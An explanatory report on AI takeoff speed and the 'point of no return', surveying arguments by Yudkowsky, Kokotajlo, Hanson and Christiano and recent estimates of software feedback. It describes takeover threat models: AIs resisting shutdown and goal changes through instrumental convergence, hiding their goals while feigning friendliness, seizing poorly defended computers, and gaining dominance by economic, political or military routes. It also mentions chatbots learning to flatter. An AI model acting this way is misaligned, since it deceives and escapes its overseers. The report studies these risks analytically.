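# Fast takeoff and the point of no return: Yudkowsky's arguments and the economic, political and military routes to irreversible AI dominance

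## What takeoff, takeover and point of no return mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs. People who study the risk distinguish the takeover from the point of no return, an earlier day after which those who want to prevent it can no longer do so. The two may be years apart. In between, life could look fairly ordinary. Governments would still pass laws and companies would still have human directors, but nothing they could do would change the outcome much.

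Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* gave the distinction between takeover and the point of no return its standard form. Kokotajlo, a forecaster, now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*. He wrote the post because people kept bringing up dates for advanced AI when planning their careers, and he thought they were counting back from the wrong date. A research programme that produces results a year before the takeover is wasted if the last chance to use them passed three years before the takeover. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who had made the same point about catastrophes in general. Ord's example was climate change, where the effects come long after the causes, so the time to focus on is when people can still act.

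Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher born in 1979, attended neither high school nor college. His arguments about fast and irreversible AI development predate Kokotajlo's. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its original aim, Clara Collier recalls in *More Was Possible* (2025), was to build a superintelligence, but he soon began to worry about the risks, and the organisation changed its purpose accordingly. In 2009 he also founded LessWrong, the website that hosts much of this debate. Collier disagrees with much of what he writes but calls him the founder of the field of AI safety. Four of his works matter most here. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is about how much further an AI improves when it uses its abilities to improve itself. *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long list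 of reasons to expect the first dangerous AI to kill everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with MIRI's president Nate Soares, makes the case to the general public. According to a summary in AI Frontiers (2025), its thesis is that humans will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build. The most recent is a May 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

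### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at all important kinds of thinking, including science, strategy and persuasion. *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's position by Rob Bensinger, Mitchell Howe and colleagues (2025), suggests picturing, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking in a week, although *The Problem* concedes that their experiments would not keep pace, because thinking faster does not speed up physical tests.

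Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Mild cases already exist. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly, and because people tend to like flattery, the chatbots learn to flatter. A system has a "goal" in this sense, whether or not it has feelings, if it keeps steering events towards a particular outcome and finds another way when something blocks the first, much as the chess program Stockfish does.

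Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff is too quick for institutions to respond, and authors' definitions range from hours to months. If an AI matched its developers' abilities in March and surpassed every living scientist by May, most parliaments would not have had time to pass a law in response. A slow takeoff lasts years and has large, visible effects before superintelligence arrives. Whole professions might shrink, and AI might be a major issue in two or three elections.

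Authors define fast takeoff differently, and some of the disagreements about takeoff come from that. Collier defines it partly by its shape, as a rapid and sharp rise from below human ability to above it on most or all intellectual tasks. But progress can be smooth and still fast. Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials are those of Yudkowsky and Soares's book), points out that *AI 2027* extrapolates from predictable, continuous progress and still arrives at an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier. Whether anyone can step in depends more on how many months the takeoff lasts than on how smooth it is.

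Takeover is the event in which AI gains decisive power. Kokotajlo describes the obvious picture as AI in firm political control of the world, ordering humans about and monopolising violence. A clear case would be a world in which every large army obeyed an AI system and no government could countermand its orders.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate the world against all opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. For example, the only state with modern missiles and satellites in 1800 would have had such an advantage. The holder could be a country, a company or an AI. Having the advantage is different from taking over, because the holder might choose not to use it.

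The point of no return is the time after which a given group, with given means, can no longer significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover. It can therefore differ between groups. A government that can order data centres to close may still have years left when a charity that can only publish research has run out of time. Kokotajlo had in mind people working to reduce AI risk, himself included. He thought their point of no return might come years before the milestones forecasters usually watch for, such as the world economy doubling within four years, and that they might lose their influence gradually rather than in a day.

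### Instrumental convergence

An AI might seek power even if nobody built it to. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals require the same intermediate steps.

An AI that aims to make paperclips and one that aims to prove theorems have unrelated goals, but each will achieve more of its goal with more computers, energy and money, and less if someone switches it off. Even without a survival instinct, each therefore has a reason to stay on if it can plan a little. Each also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a theorem-prover that engineers rewrote to make paperclips would prove fewer theorems.

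According to Bensinger and colleagues, humans matter to the AI's plans for three reasons. They can switch it off, they can build a rival AI with other goals, and they live on land, energy and matter that it could use for something else. None of these reasons requires the AI to hate people. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip-making AI would end up with fewer paperclips if it left people alive, because it could have made more from their atoms.

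The argument applies to an AI that plans over long periods and whose model of the world includes its own off switch. Stockfish plays relentlessly to win, but anybody can unplug it in the middle of a game because it models only the chessboard. Bensinger and colleagues expect companies to build AI that the argument does apply to, because companies want to sell AI that can finish long and difficult projects, which requires getting past obstacles. This is a reasonable prediction about what companies will build, but it doesn't cover every possible AI. The argument would be much weaker for a system that did one short task and stopped. An AI with every reason to resist shutdown may also be unable to, and engineers can simply switch off a weak one.

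Yudkowsky says the paperclip-making AI would have reason to persuade its programmers that it is friendly and to hide its real goals until it is nearly certain to win. If he is right, open conflict will begin only after people have lost the means to stop the AI, and those who wait for an unmistakable act of aggression will respond too late.

An AI, or many AIs together, could gain irreversible dominance by an economic, political or military route. On the economic route, firms and governments come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody is willing to accept the losses from switching it off. On the political route, AI gains so much influence over voters and officials that no institution with the authority to stop it will do so. On the military route, AI gains weapons or technology that human force can no longer defeat. An AI could take all three routes at once.

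### Who said what

Yudkowsky coined only some of this vocabulary, though readers often credit him with all of it. The intelligence explosion is the mathematician I. J. Good's idea, as Yudkowsky says in the first line of his 2013 paper. Yudkowsky's own phrase "first critical try" means the first time an AI operates at a level where misalignment would be fatal and nobody could correct it. In *AGI Ruin*, he says a failure at that point would kill everybody on Earth, after which "we don't get to try again".

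Kokotajlo's post is the standard statement of the AI point of no return. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that carries the post on its site, dates it to October 2020. Some sixty later posts and comments on LessWrong and its sister forum link to it, the latest from January 2026. The phrase is ordinary English, and Ord had already used it in the remark that Kokotajlo quotes.

Yudkowsky's LessWrong page lists him as an author of at least one text that does use the phrase, though in a different sense. *The Problem*, which Bensinger mostly wrote and Yudkowsky reviewed, uses "the point of no return" for the moment when superintelligence first exists, and says that this moment will be hard to forecast. *Irretrievability*, the fullest recent statement of Yudkowsky's own view, does not use the phrase. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* uses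 it for another event, the start of the intelligence explosion.

These definitions can place the point of no return at different times. Suppose that several companies are each a year away from a dangerous AI, that nobody knows how to align it, and that no government will be persuaded in time. By Kokotajlo's definition, the people trying to prevent the disaster have already passed the point of no return. By the definition in *The Problem*, it is still a year away, because no superintelligence exists yet. The first critical try is also in the future, because nobody has turned the AI on. Kokotajlo's definition is more useful for deciding what to do this year, so this report uses it from here on.

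### Speed and irreversibility

Yudkowsky claims that AI could pass quickly from roughly human ability to overwhelming ability. He also claims that a sufficiently bad failure with such an AI would leave nobody able to try again. Either claim could be true without the other, though both critics and supporters tend to treat them as one.

Collier thinks the second claim depends on the first. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she thinks people will have more than one chance to get it right. She reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her review, said his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, because without some radical break between present systems and the dangerous ones, she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

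Harms, who works at MIRI, replies with the case of an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late, leaving humanity one chance to deflect it. Engineers have learned a great deal from earlier space missions that will help, but the number of chances depends on the consequences of a miss, not on how familiar the technology is. Harms adds that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately built the story in the middle of their book around AIs that cannot improve themselves much until well after humanity has lost power, to show that their argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in 2026. He treats rapidity, where events outrun people's ability to learn and react, and ruin, where a bad enough failure rules out another attempt, as different sources of trouble in a project. He complains that people who hear him say "one shot" think he means a superintelligence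 would win instantly.

Harms and Yudkowsky are logically right that ten years of work with weaker AIs would be practice, not a second attempt at the real task. But a weaker form of Collier's objection survives, and it matters a good deal. Irreversibility determines how bad a failure would be, but the likelihood of failure is still open, and a slow takeoff could reduce it by giving people more time to practise. Harms grants as much when he says he would welcome a long, slow period of exposure to AI that is not yet extremely dangerous. To get from "we have one try" to "we will almost certainly fail", Yudkowsky must also show that lessons from the weaker systems will be too few or will not carry over. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from failure being permanent.

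A fast takeoff can also occur without a point of no return. An AI might go from human level to far beyond it in a month, on machines that its operators can still turn off. This would count as a fast takeoff because institutions would have no time to respond, but if something went wrong, the operators could shut the system down and start again. Yudkowsky would doubt that they could shut down such a capable AI. He may well be right, but then the situation would be irreversible because the AI could prevent a shutdown, and it could do so whether it had taken a month or ten years to become that capable.

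Kokotajlo was already considering takeoffs that are slow but irreversible before he wrote his post on the point of no return. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a gradual, or "soft", takeoff could still end with one party able to dominate the rest. He described the piece as at best one argument among many. But if this outcome is even possible, a slow takeoff does not guarantee safety. A country might spend a decade handing its power grid, payments and air defences to AI in small, popular steps, with plenty of time to debate each one, and then find that it could not take them back.

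## Why Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to advance abruptly

Irreversible failure does not require a fast takeoff, but Yudkowsky has long expected one. His reasoning begins with Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better one could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good was hopeful about this. He claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He also said that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to explain how people can control it, a condition that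 quotations often leave out.

Good's argument has a gap, because "better" could mean only slightly better. If the first machine improves on its makers by 10 per cent, the next adds 5 percentage points, the next 2.5 and so on, the improvements can continue forever without totalling more than 20 per cent. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Yudkowsky treats that as the open question in his 2013 paper. The answer depends on the size of the gains from self-improvement, which he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

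### The Chicago reactor and the three cases

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago, to show how much depends on the size of these returns. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in stages. At each stage the neutron count climbed and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later.

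The pile's k was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled about every 1,155 generations. Each doubling took as long as two minutes because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came from fission products that took time to break down. The prompt neutrons, which a splitting atom releases at once, had a k of 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so growth depended on the delayed ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took Fermi twenty-eight minutes would have taken less than a second and a half.

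For an AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and the delay between generations is how long the AI must wait before it can use what it has gained. With the same k above 1, an AI that needs a new chip factory for each improvement will grow slowly, while one that can rewrite its code and run the better version the same day will grow very fast. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and he points out where the comparison fails. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate that the pile would go critical between its fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers, but nobody can do a similar calculation for a mind. An AI might also try to undo the controls placed on it, which uranium cannot do.

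When k is below 1, Yudkowsky calls the result an intelligence fizzle. Suppose each equal step up in ability takes exponentially more work, so that w units of work return log(w) units of improvement. With 1,000 units and logarithms to base ten, an AI gains 3. If it reinvests those, it has 1,003 units of work, which return 3.0013, and further rounds change almost nothing. Engineers in such a world might build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that a million copies accomplish little more than one, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

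If k is slightly above 1, the result is what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence combustion. The world economy already behaves this way. People make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and output grows roughly exponentially. AI would be one more contributor among billions, and the economy would gradually speed up. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the doubling time of world output could fall to between a month and a year. Such growth would be enormously disruptive, but people would have some chance to react.

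Yudkowsky himself expects an intelligence explosion, in which the prompt k is far above 1. The AI makes large gains from better code and from hardware it can get immediately, and each gain quickly makes the next one possible. By the time it runs out of quick improvements, it is smart enough to find ways around the slow ones. In 2013 he was very unsure how long the AI would take to reach superintelligence, and said it might be "months or years, or days or seconds".

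### What evolution shows about the returns

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence. If each step up in intelligence were ten times as hard as the last, *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer to evolve from *Homo erectus* than *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. By his figures, it took less time, about 1.8 million years compared with about 3.2 million.

The dates are observations, but Yudkowsky infers that the two periods contain similar amounts of mental progress. He raises the obvious objection himself, that he might have picked three fossils that suit his argument. He answers, with what he admits is some hand-waving, that tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes all suggest steady or accelerating progress.

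A subtler objection is that selection for intelligence may have been stronger in the later period, which would hide a rise in the difficulty of each step. Yudkowsky replies with standard population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s probability of spreading through the whole population, and if it succeeds, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a hundredth of that advantage, the chance falls to 0.06 per cent and the time rises to 87,500 generations, which at twenty years each is nearly the whole period since *Homo erectus* appeared. If improvements to the brain had brought advantages that small, evolution would have nearly stopped.

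This constraint is real, but it applies to fitness rather than intelligence. If early humans preferred the cleverest available mate, a tiny gain in cleverness could have led to many more offspring. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility but thinks it can explain only part of the record.

He also argues from brain size. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let our ancestors do the same thinking with slightly less energy. If extra thinking had been of little use to them, natural selection would have favored using the saved energy elsewhere, and brains would have shrunk. Brains grew, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. This reasoning is fairly tight, but it shows only that the returns on extra thinking had not collapsed by the time humans evolved. Yudkowsky concedes that he can infer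 very little from it about how large those returns were.

Yudkowsky's longest inference is from evolution to engineering. Evolution keeps whichever random changes help, so it almost never finds designs that are useless when half built, such as a freely rotating wheel. Engineers can plan, so he expects that wherever evolution had a smooth path, engineers and AIs will find one at least as smooth. He also sees no reason why minds should suddenly become harder to improve just above the human level, given how badly people do at tasks as simple as multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads.

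A sceptic could accept the fossil evidence and still deny that it applies to the next step. People may outclass chimpanzees mainly because language lets them pass on what they learn, so discoveries accumulate over centuries and across millions of people. A species can gain language only once, so a cleverer machine would not get that advantage again. Yudkowsky answers that people may have gained only a small part of the possible benefit from sharing knowledge, since AIs could copy themselves and hand over whole skills. He is also "extremely skeptical" that every large threshold lies in the past. That seems a reasonable guess, but he offers no evidence that would settle it, and he says himself that growth records are a poor way to confirm or refute such claims.

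### Rewriting the mind and adding hardware

People have invented farming, writing, science and computers, and each has helped with later advances. But nobody has used them to enlarge the human brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite the way it learns. Yudkowsky infers that an AI able to make such changes to itself would improve much faster than humanity has.

Yudkowsky had already put this argument in mathematical form in 2008, in a debate with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise. Someone who spends the interest on a bond gains the same amount every year (y = mt), while someone who uses it to buy more bonds gains in proportion to what they already hold (dy/dt = my), so their wealth grows exponentially. Technology already grows roughly exponentially while the brains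 behind it stay the same. If the brains improve too, Yudkowsky argues, progress should either shoot upwards or stop because improvements fail to lead to more improvements. A gentle rise would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he thinks very unlikely.

Yudkowsky makes a gradual rise sound rarer than it is. Suppose that an AI improves at a rate proportional to its ability raised to some power p, and that its first doubling takes a year. If p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and ten doublings take just under two years. If p is 1, ten doublings take ten years. If p is one half, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and ten take about 75 years. For any p between 0 and 1, successive doublings take longer but progress never stops, so a slow takeoff in this simple model doesn't require a finely tuned value of p. Researchers have since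 tried to estimate the true value.

Yudkowsky responds to the slow cases by arguing that if one design would need a century to reach superintelligence, other projects will keep trying other designs until somebody finds a faster one, and the slow design will no longer matter. This is a good reason to watch the fastest available path, but it doesn't show that a fast path exists.

By 2013 Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than faster computers, although as a teenager he used to ask what would happen once computers that doubled in speed every eighteen months were doing the research. Computers are already much faster than brains at sequential work. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so a one-second thought can contain only about a hundred sequential steps, while a processor from 2013 could run about a hundred trillion in a day. A fast thinker must still wait for its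 experiments, and Yudkowsky compares this wait to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile. He doubts that the wait would be long in most fields, because most laboratories close at night, which suggests that thinking limits research more than equipment does. Particle physics and astronomy are exceptions, because researchers there schedule every minute on their instruments.

An AI might get extra hardware without waiting for anyone to build a factory. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It then finds flaws in ordinary software and takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or earns money and rents computers. Every later improvement to its code runs on far more machines and so is worth more, just as each neutron in a larger pile meets more uranium. The extra hardware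 alone could raise k from below 1 to above 1.

He expects AIs to favour quick gains like these because quick gains compound. An investment that returns 0.1 per cent every hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that multiplies a hundredfold over the same year. People already rent computers and break into them, but how much smarter an AI would become with more computers is an inference, and Yudkowsky says he knows relatively little about this kind of return.

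Yudkowsky also thinks that an AI would have less to beat than the size of humanity suggests. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played an internet game against a team of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human brains combine poorly. He adds that few people are scientists and that scientists spend little of their time on the hardest part of a problem. He concludes that a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy as much effective thinking as humanity devotes to AI research, though one chess game is weak evidence for such a large claim.

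If these arguments are right, Good's condition for an intelligence explosion, a machine that surpasses people at everything, is stricter than necessary. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection cannot write a computer science paper, yet it produced human beings. At the other extreme, if a fast AI with von Neumann's ability could not improve on its own design, people couldn't either. Yudkowsky's median guess for the ability required is somewhere between unusually good self-optimising software and a fast von Neumann. An explosion could therefore begin with an AI that is excellent at computer science but poor at persuading people.

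### Hanson's objection that improvements leak

Hanson agreed that a new technology could make growth much faster, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together, with no single project far in front. His example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better tools, including better computers. Engelbart's team set out to improve its tools and use them to make further improvements. In 1968 it showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. But this lead didn't result in anything like a takeover. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few brilliant ideas, and the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

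Hanson argued that a leader's advantage shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when they buy parts from one another, since rivals can then copy or buy whatever works. It grows when one win helps pay for the next, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. He also argued that leaks have become more common over history. The ancestor of present life seems to have eliminated every other form of life, but latecomers to farming and industry did much better.

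He thought AI would follow the later pattern. New technologies tend to appear in a confusing variety of forms and then converge on a common design, after which improvements spread more easily. He also thought that a mind needs an enormous amount of learned content as well as a clever structure, and that people who share their work will accumulate that content faster than a loner who starts from scratch.

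Yudkowsky replied that an AI's improvements would mostly stay inside the AI that made them. Two AIs shown the same apple would each form their own internal concept of it, and neither could read the other's. A change to one program's code would not help a program with a different design. In 2008 there was hardly any trade in ready-made knowledge between AI systems, and he saw no reason to expect that to change before takeoff began.

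His 2013 paper also compares countries with species. China's economy was then growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3, because a poorer country can import knowledge that others have already worked out. Chimpanzees never caught up with humans in this way, because useful human genes did not spread to them. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to be more like species than like countries. A project's seven-day lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage if each day's gains helped produce the next day's. With large enough returns, he argued, one project would win almost regardless of the other conditions.

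Yudkowsky doubted that people would be safe even if Hanson were right. AIs could trade improvements with one another, but nobody can install those improvements in a human brain, so humanity would be like a country no one can invest in.

Hanson was not persuaded. He said the flaws in the human mind show that better minds are possible, but not that anyone will find the improvements quickly. He compared seeing these flaws to noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

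Hanson's prediction about sharing has since proved more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Rival companies train broadly similar neural networks on overlapping collections of text, and published methods spread quickly. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved a little toward Hanson's view, after seeing how much faster chess programs improved once their programmers shared code. Yudkowsky was closer about generality. He had doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-like skill in, say, biology research that was useless at everything else, and today's leading systems do many different jobs.

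This history may be a poor guide once AI does most of the research. A small lead in research ability would then help produce a larger one, and the leading company would have a strong reason to stop publishing.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also disagreed with Yudkowsky about takeoff, though he shares much of his worry about misaligned AI. Christiano expects AI to change the world very quickly, but he thinks weaker versions will change it first. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

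Either doubling would be extraordinarily fast. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes more than twenty years to double, and doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent. Christiano expects the four-year doubling first because he thinks that before anyone has AI powerful enough to make the economy grow by 100 per cent in a year, somebody will have somewhat worse AI that makes it grow by perhaps 50 per cent. He guessed that the gap would be years, rather than months or decades.

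Yudkowsky responded to the essay live on 14 September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly. MIRI (2021) published a transcript of the exchange on 22 November. Instead of the run-up Christiano predicted, Yudkowsky expected economic growth to look ordinary until a sufficiently capable AI caused a catastrophe. That could happen if laws, habits and physical bottlenecks kept AI from adding much to output while AI research advanced quickly. Yudkowsky also objected to Christiano's slogan that a slower takeoff means faster progress. Christiano meant that AI's large effects would come earlier relative to superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought the wording disingenuous, because people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect those effects at a later date.

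The test is easier to pass than it sounds. The LessWrong page *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can completely replace human workers and its output triples every year. If human output is 100, world output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only about 1. The total rose from 101 to 200 over those four years, and a little ordinary human growth makes that a full doubling. This counts as a slow takeoff, even though AI output grows from about a hundredth of human output to three times human output in five years.

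If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI was producing an eighth as much as people. Over the previous four years, AI would have added only about 12 per cent to world output. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI's contribution grows by more or less than about threefold a year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both use human evolution to support their views. Yudkowsky argues that a steady process made modest changes to an ape's brain and produced a species that went to the Moon, which suggests to him that minds have thresholds. Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, not for technology, so scientific ability stayed low until it improved fitness, and then rose quickly. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities and sell each partial success, so he doubts they will leave a large,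 easy gain unexploited.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed similarly about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016. Yudkowsky saw a jump. Christiano thought he was overestimating it, and asked whether the arrival of neural networks would even be noticeable on a graph of chess programs' strength over time. Christiano expects surprises mainly in areas where few people have invested much, and smoother progress where a lot of money is at stake. In a later conversation, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from just 100,000 frames. If the report was true, he said, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to the most general kind of AI then under development. He added that he was having trouble finding out how many frames its predecessor would have needed, a number required to measure the jump.

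Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they look at history differently. Christiano looks at things people pay for, such as output or playing strength, which usually rise smoothly because many small advances add up. Yudkowsky asks what is producing the rise and whether that is about to change. He has a point, since a smooth record is weak evidence about a change that has not happened yet. The neutron counts in Chicago had levelled off each time before 3:25, so anyone who looked only at them would have expected the next one to level off too.

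But his forecast is hard to test, because until the catastrophe, a world in which he is right about growth looks just like one in which nothing much is going to happen. A four-year doubling of world output would count heavily against the forecast, but none had occurred as of December 2026.

### Whether his conclusion still needs speed

Yudkowsky's case used to rely heavily on a fast takeoff. In 2008 he warned that people could not count on having time to react. In 2013 he wrote that plans that rely on people to restrain or punish AIs would probably fail in the long run, because an AI could grow very fast by human standards.

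Even then he did not insist on extreme speed. Hanson summarised him as predicting that an AI could go from unimportant to all-powerful within about a week. Yudkowsky answered that it might first take some years to bring the AI to the critical point. He also wrote, in his own list of positions in their debate, that a foom lasting two years would still be fast enough for his argument to hold. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. His argument therefore depended on secrecy as well as speed if takeoff lasted two years.

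By 2025, when he replied to Collier, Yudkowsky's argument no longer required AI to advance quickly, and in 2026 *Irretrievability* treated speed and irreversibility as separate issues. His conclusion now depends on the first critical try being the only one.

Yudkowsky can hold this view and still expect a fast takeoff, because he can predict one without basing his argument on it. But a takeoff of a few weeks would explain why people learn too little from weaker AIs, so if his argument doesn't assume one, he needs another explanation.

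## What current measurements say about the speed of takeoff

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about takeoff in 2008 with almost no data on AI that helps build AI. By late 2026 the largest AI companies were publishing such data, and researchers had a common way to think about it. Their central quantity is r, which plays roughly the same role as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor.

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and cumulative effort is all the research that anyone has done so far. Suppose people have spent a million hours improving some kind of software. If a second million hours makes it four times as efficient, r is 2. If the second million makes it only 1.6 times as efficient, r is about 0.7.

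### From r to months and years

If AI does all the research and nobody adds any chips, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research in a day. But each doubling also requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, because cumulative effort must grow by that factor to double efficiency. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

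If the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives these times:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | no finite total |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | no finite total |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When r is 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that even an infinite series of them would finish in about 20 months. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last (6 months, then 8, then 11), so progress continues without becoming an explosion.

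Software can't double in efficiency for ever, so physical limits would end the process sooner. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research group Forethought, assumes that efficiency could still grow by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI has taken over AI research. That is about 20 to 53 doublings, which Forethought equates with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. If r is 2, the first 20 doublings take all but the last day of the 20 months, so a limit at that point would affect the AI's final capabilities much more than the time it takes to reach them. The twentieth doubling would last about six hours, which is too short to train a large model, so the formula would probably fail before then.

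The six months for the first doubling is also an assumption. If it took one month, all the times in the table would be a sixth as long, and an r of 1.2 would give a total of about nine months.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how much work went into a field with how much its software improved. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. The essay puts a lot of probability on values above 1, but the estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concluded from the empirical record that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

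The historical data are a poor guide to how fast software would improve with a fixed number of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that computing power and research effort grew together over the period the estimates cover. If a company doubles its staff and its chips in the same year and its software becomes three times as efficient, an analyst may credit the staff with gains that only the extra chips made possible. The true r for research on a fixed stock of chips would then be lower than the estimate.

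Existing estimates measure training efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to run a trained model. A proper estimate would count both, and nobody knows whether research improves them at similar rates. It is also unclear whose work to count. A narrow definition leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing.

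Even a good estimate might not hold during an intelligence explosion, because economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, and an explosion would be far faster. Forethought deals with the uncertainty by drawing parameter values at random from wide ranges and running its model on each combination. That is sensible, but the results depend on the ranges it chose. Current evidence is compatible with both 20 months and 27 years.

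### Whether chips will hold research back

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. How much a fixed stock of chips slows research depends on how many of these tests clever thinking can replace. If each test occupies a thousand chips for a week, a company with ten thousand chips can run ten tests a week, whether it has a hundred AI researchers or a million.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily cognitive labour can replace computing power in research. A high σ means that it can do so easily, and a σ of 0 means that research needs the two in fixed proportions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies, using measures of research computing and wages. In its baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, but in a second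 model, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, σ was about 0. The data were limited, and whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion depends on which model is right.

A common middle assumption is that labour and experiments matter equally, so that research effort doubles only when labour grows fourfold on the same chips. In the r model, a doubling of efficiency then speeds up research by a factor of only about 1.4, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is above 2, instead of above 1 as before. At an r of 1.2, each doubling would take about a quarter longer than the one before, and the explosion in the table would become a slowdown.

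*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests researchers could get around the shortage by learning to predict large experiments from small ones, switching to methods that need less computing power, or finding improvements that need no experiments. Better software could also make each experiment cheaper. If the cost of experiments fell as fast as the cost of AI labour, the threshold would fall back to 1.

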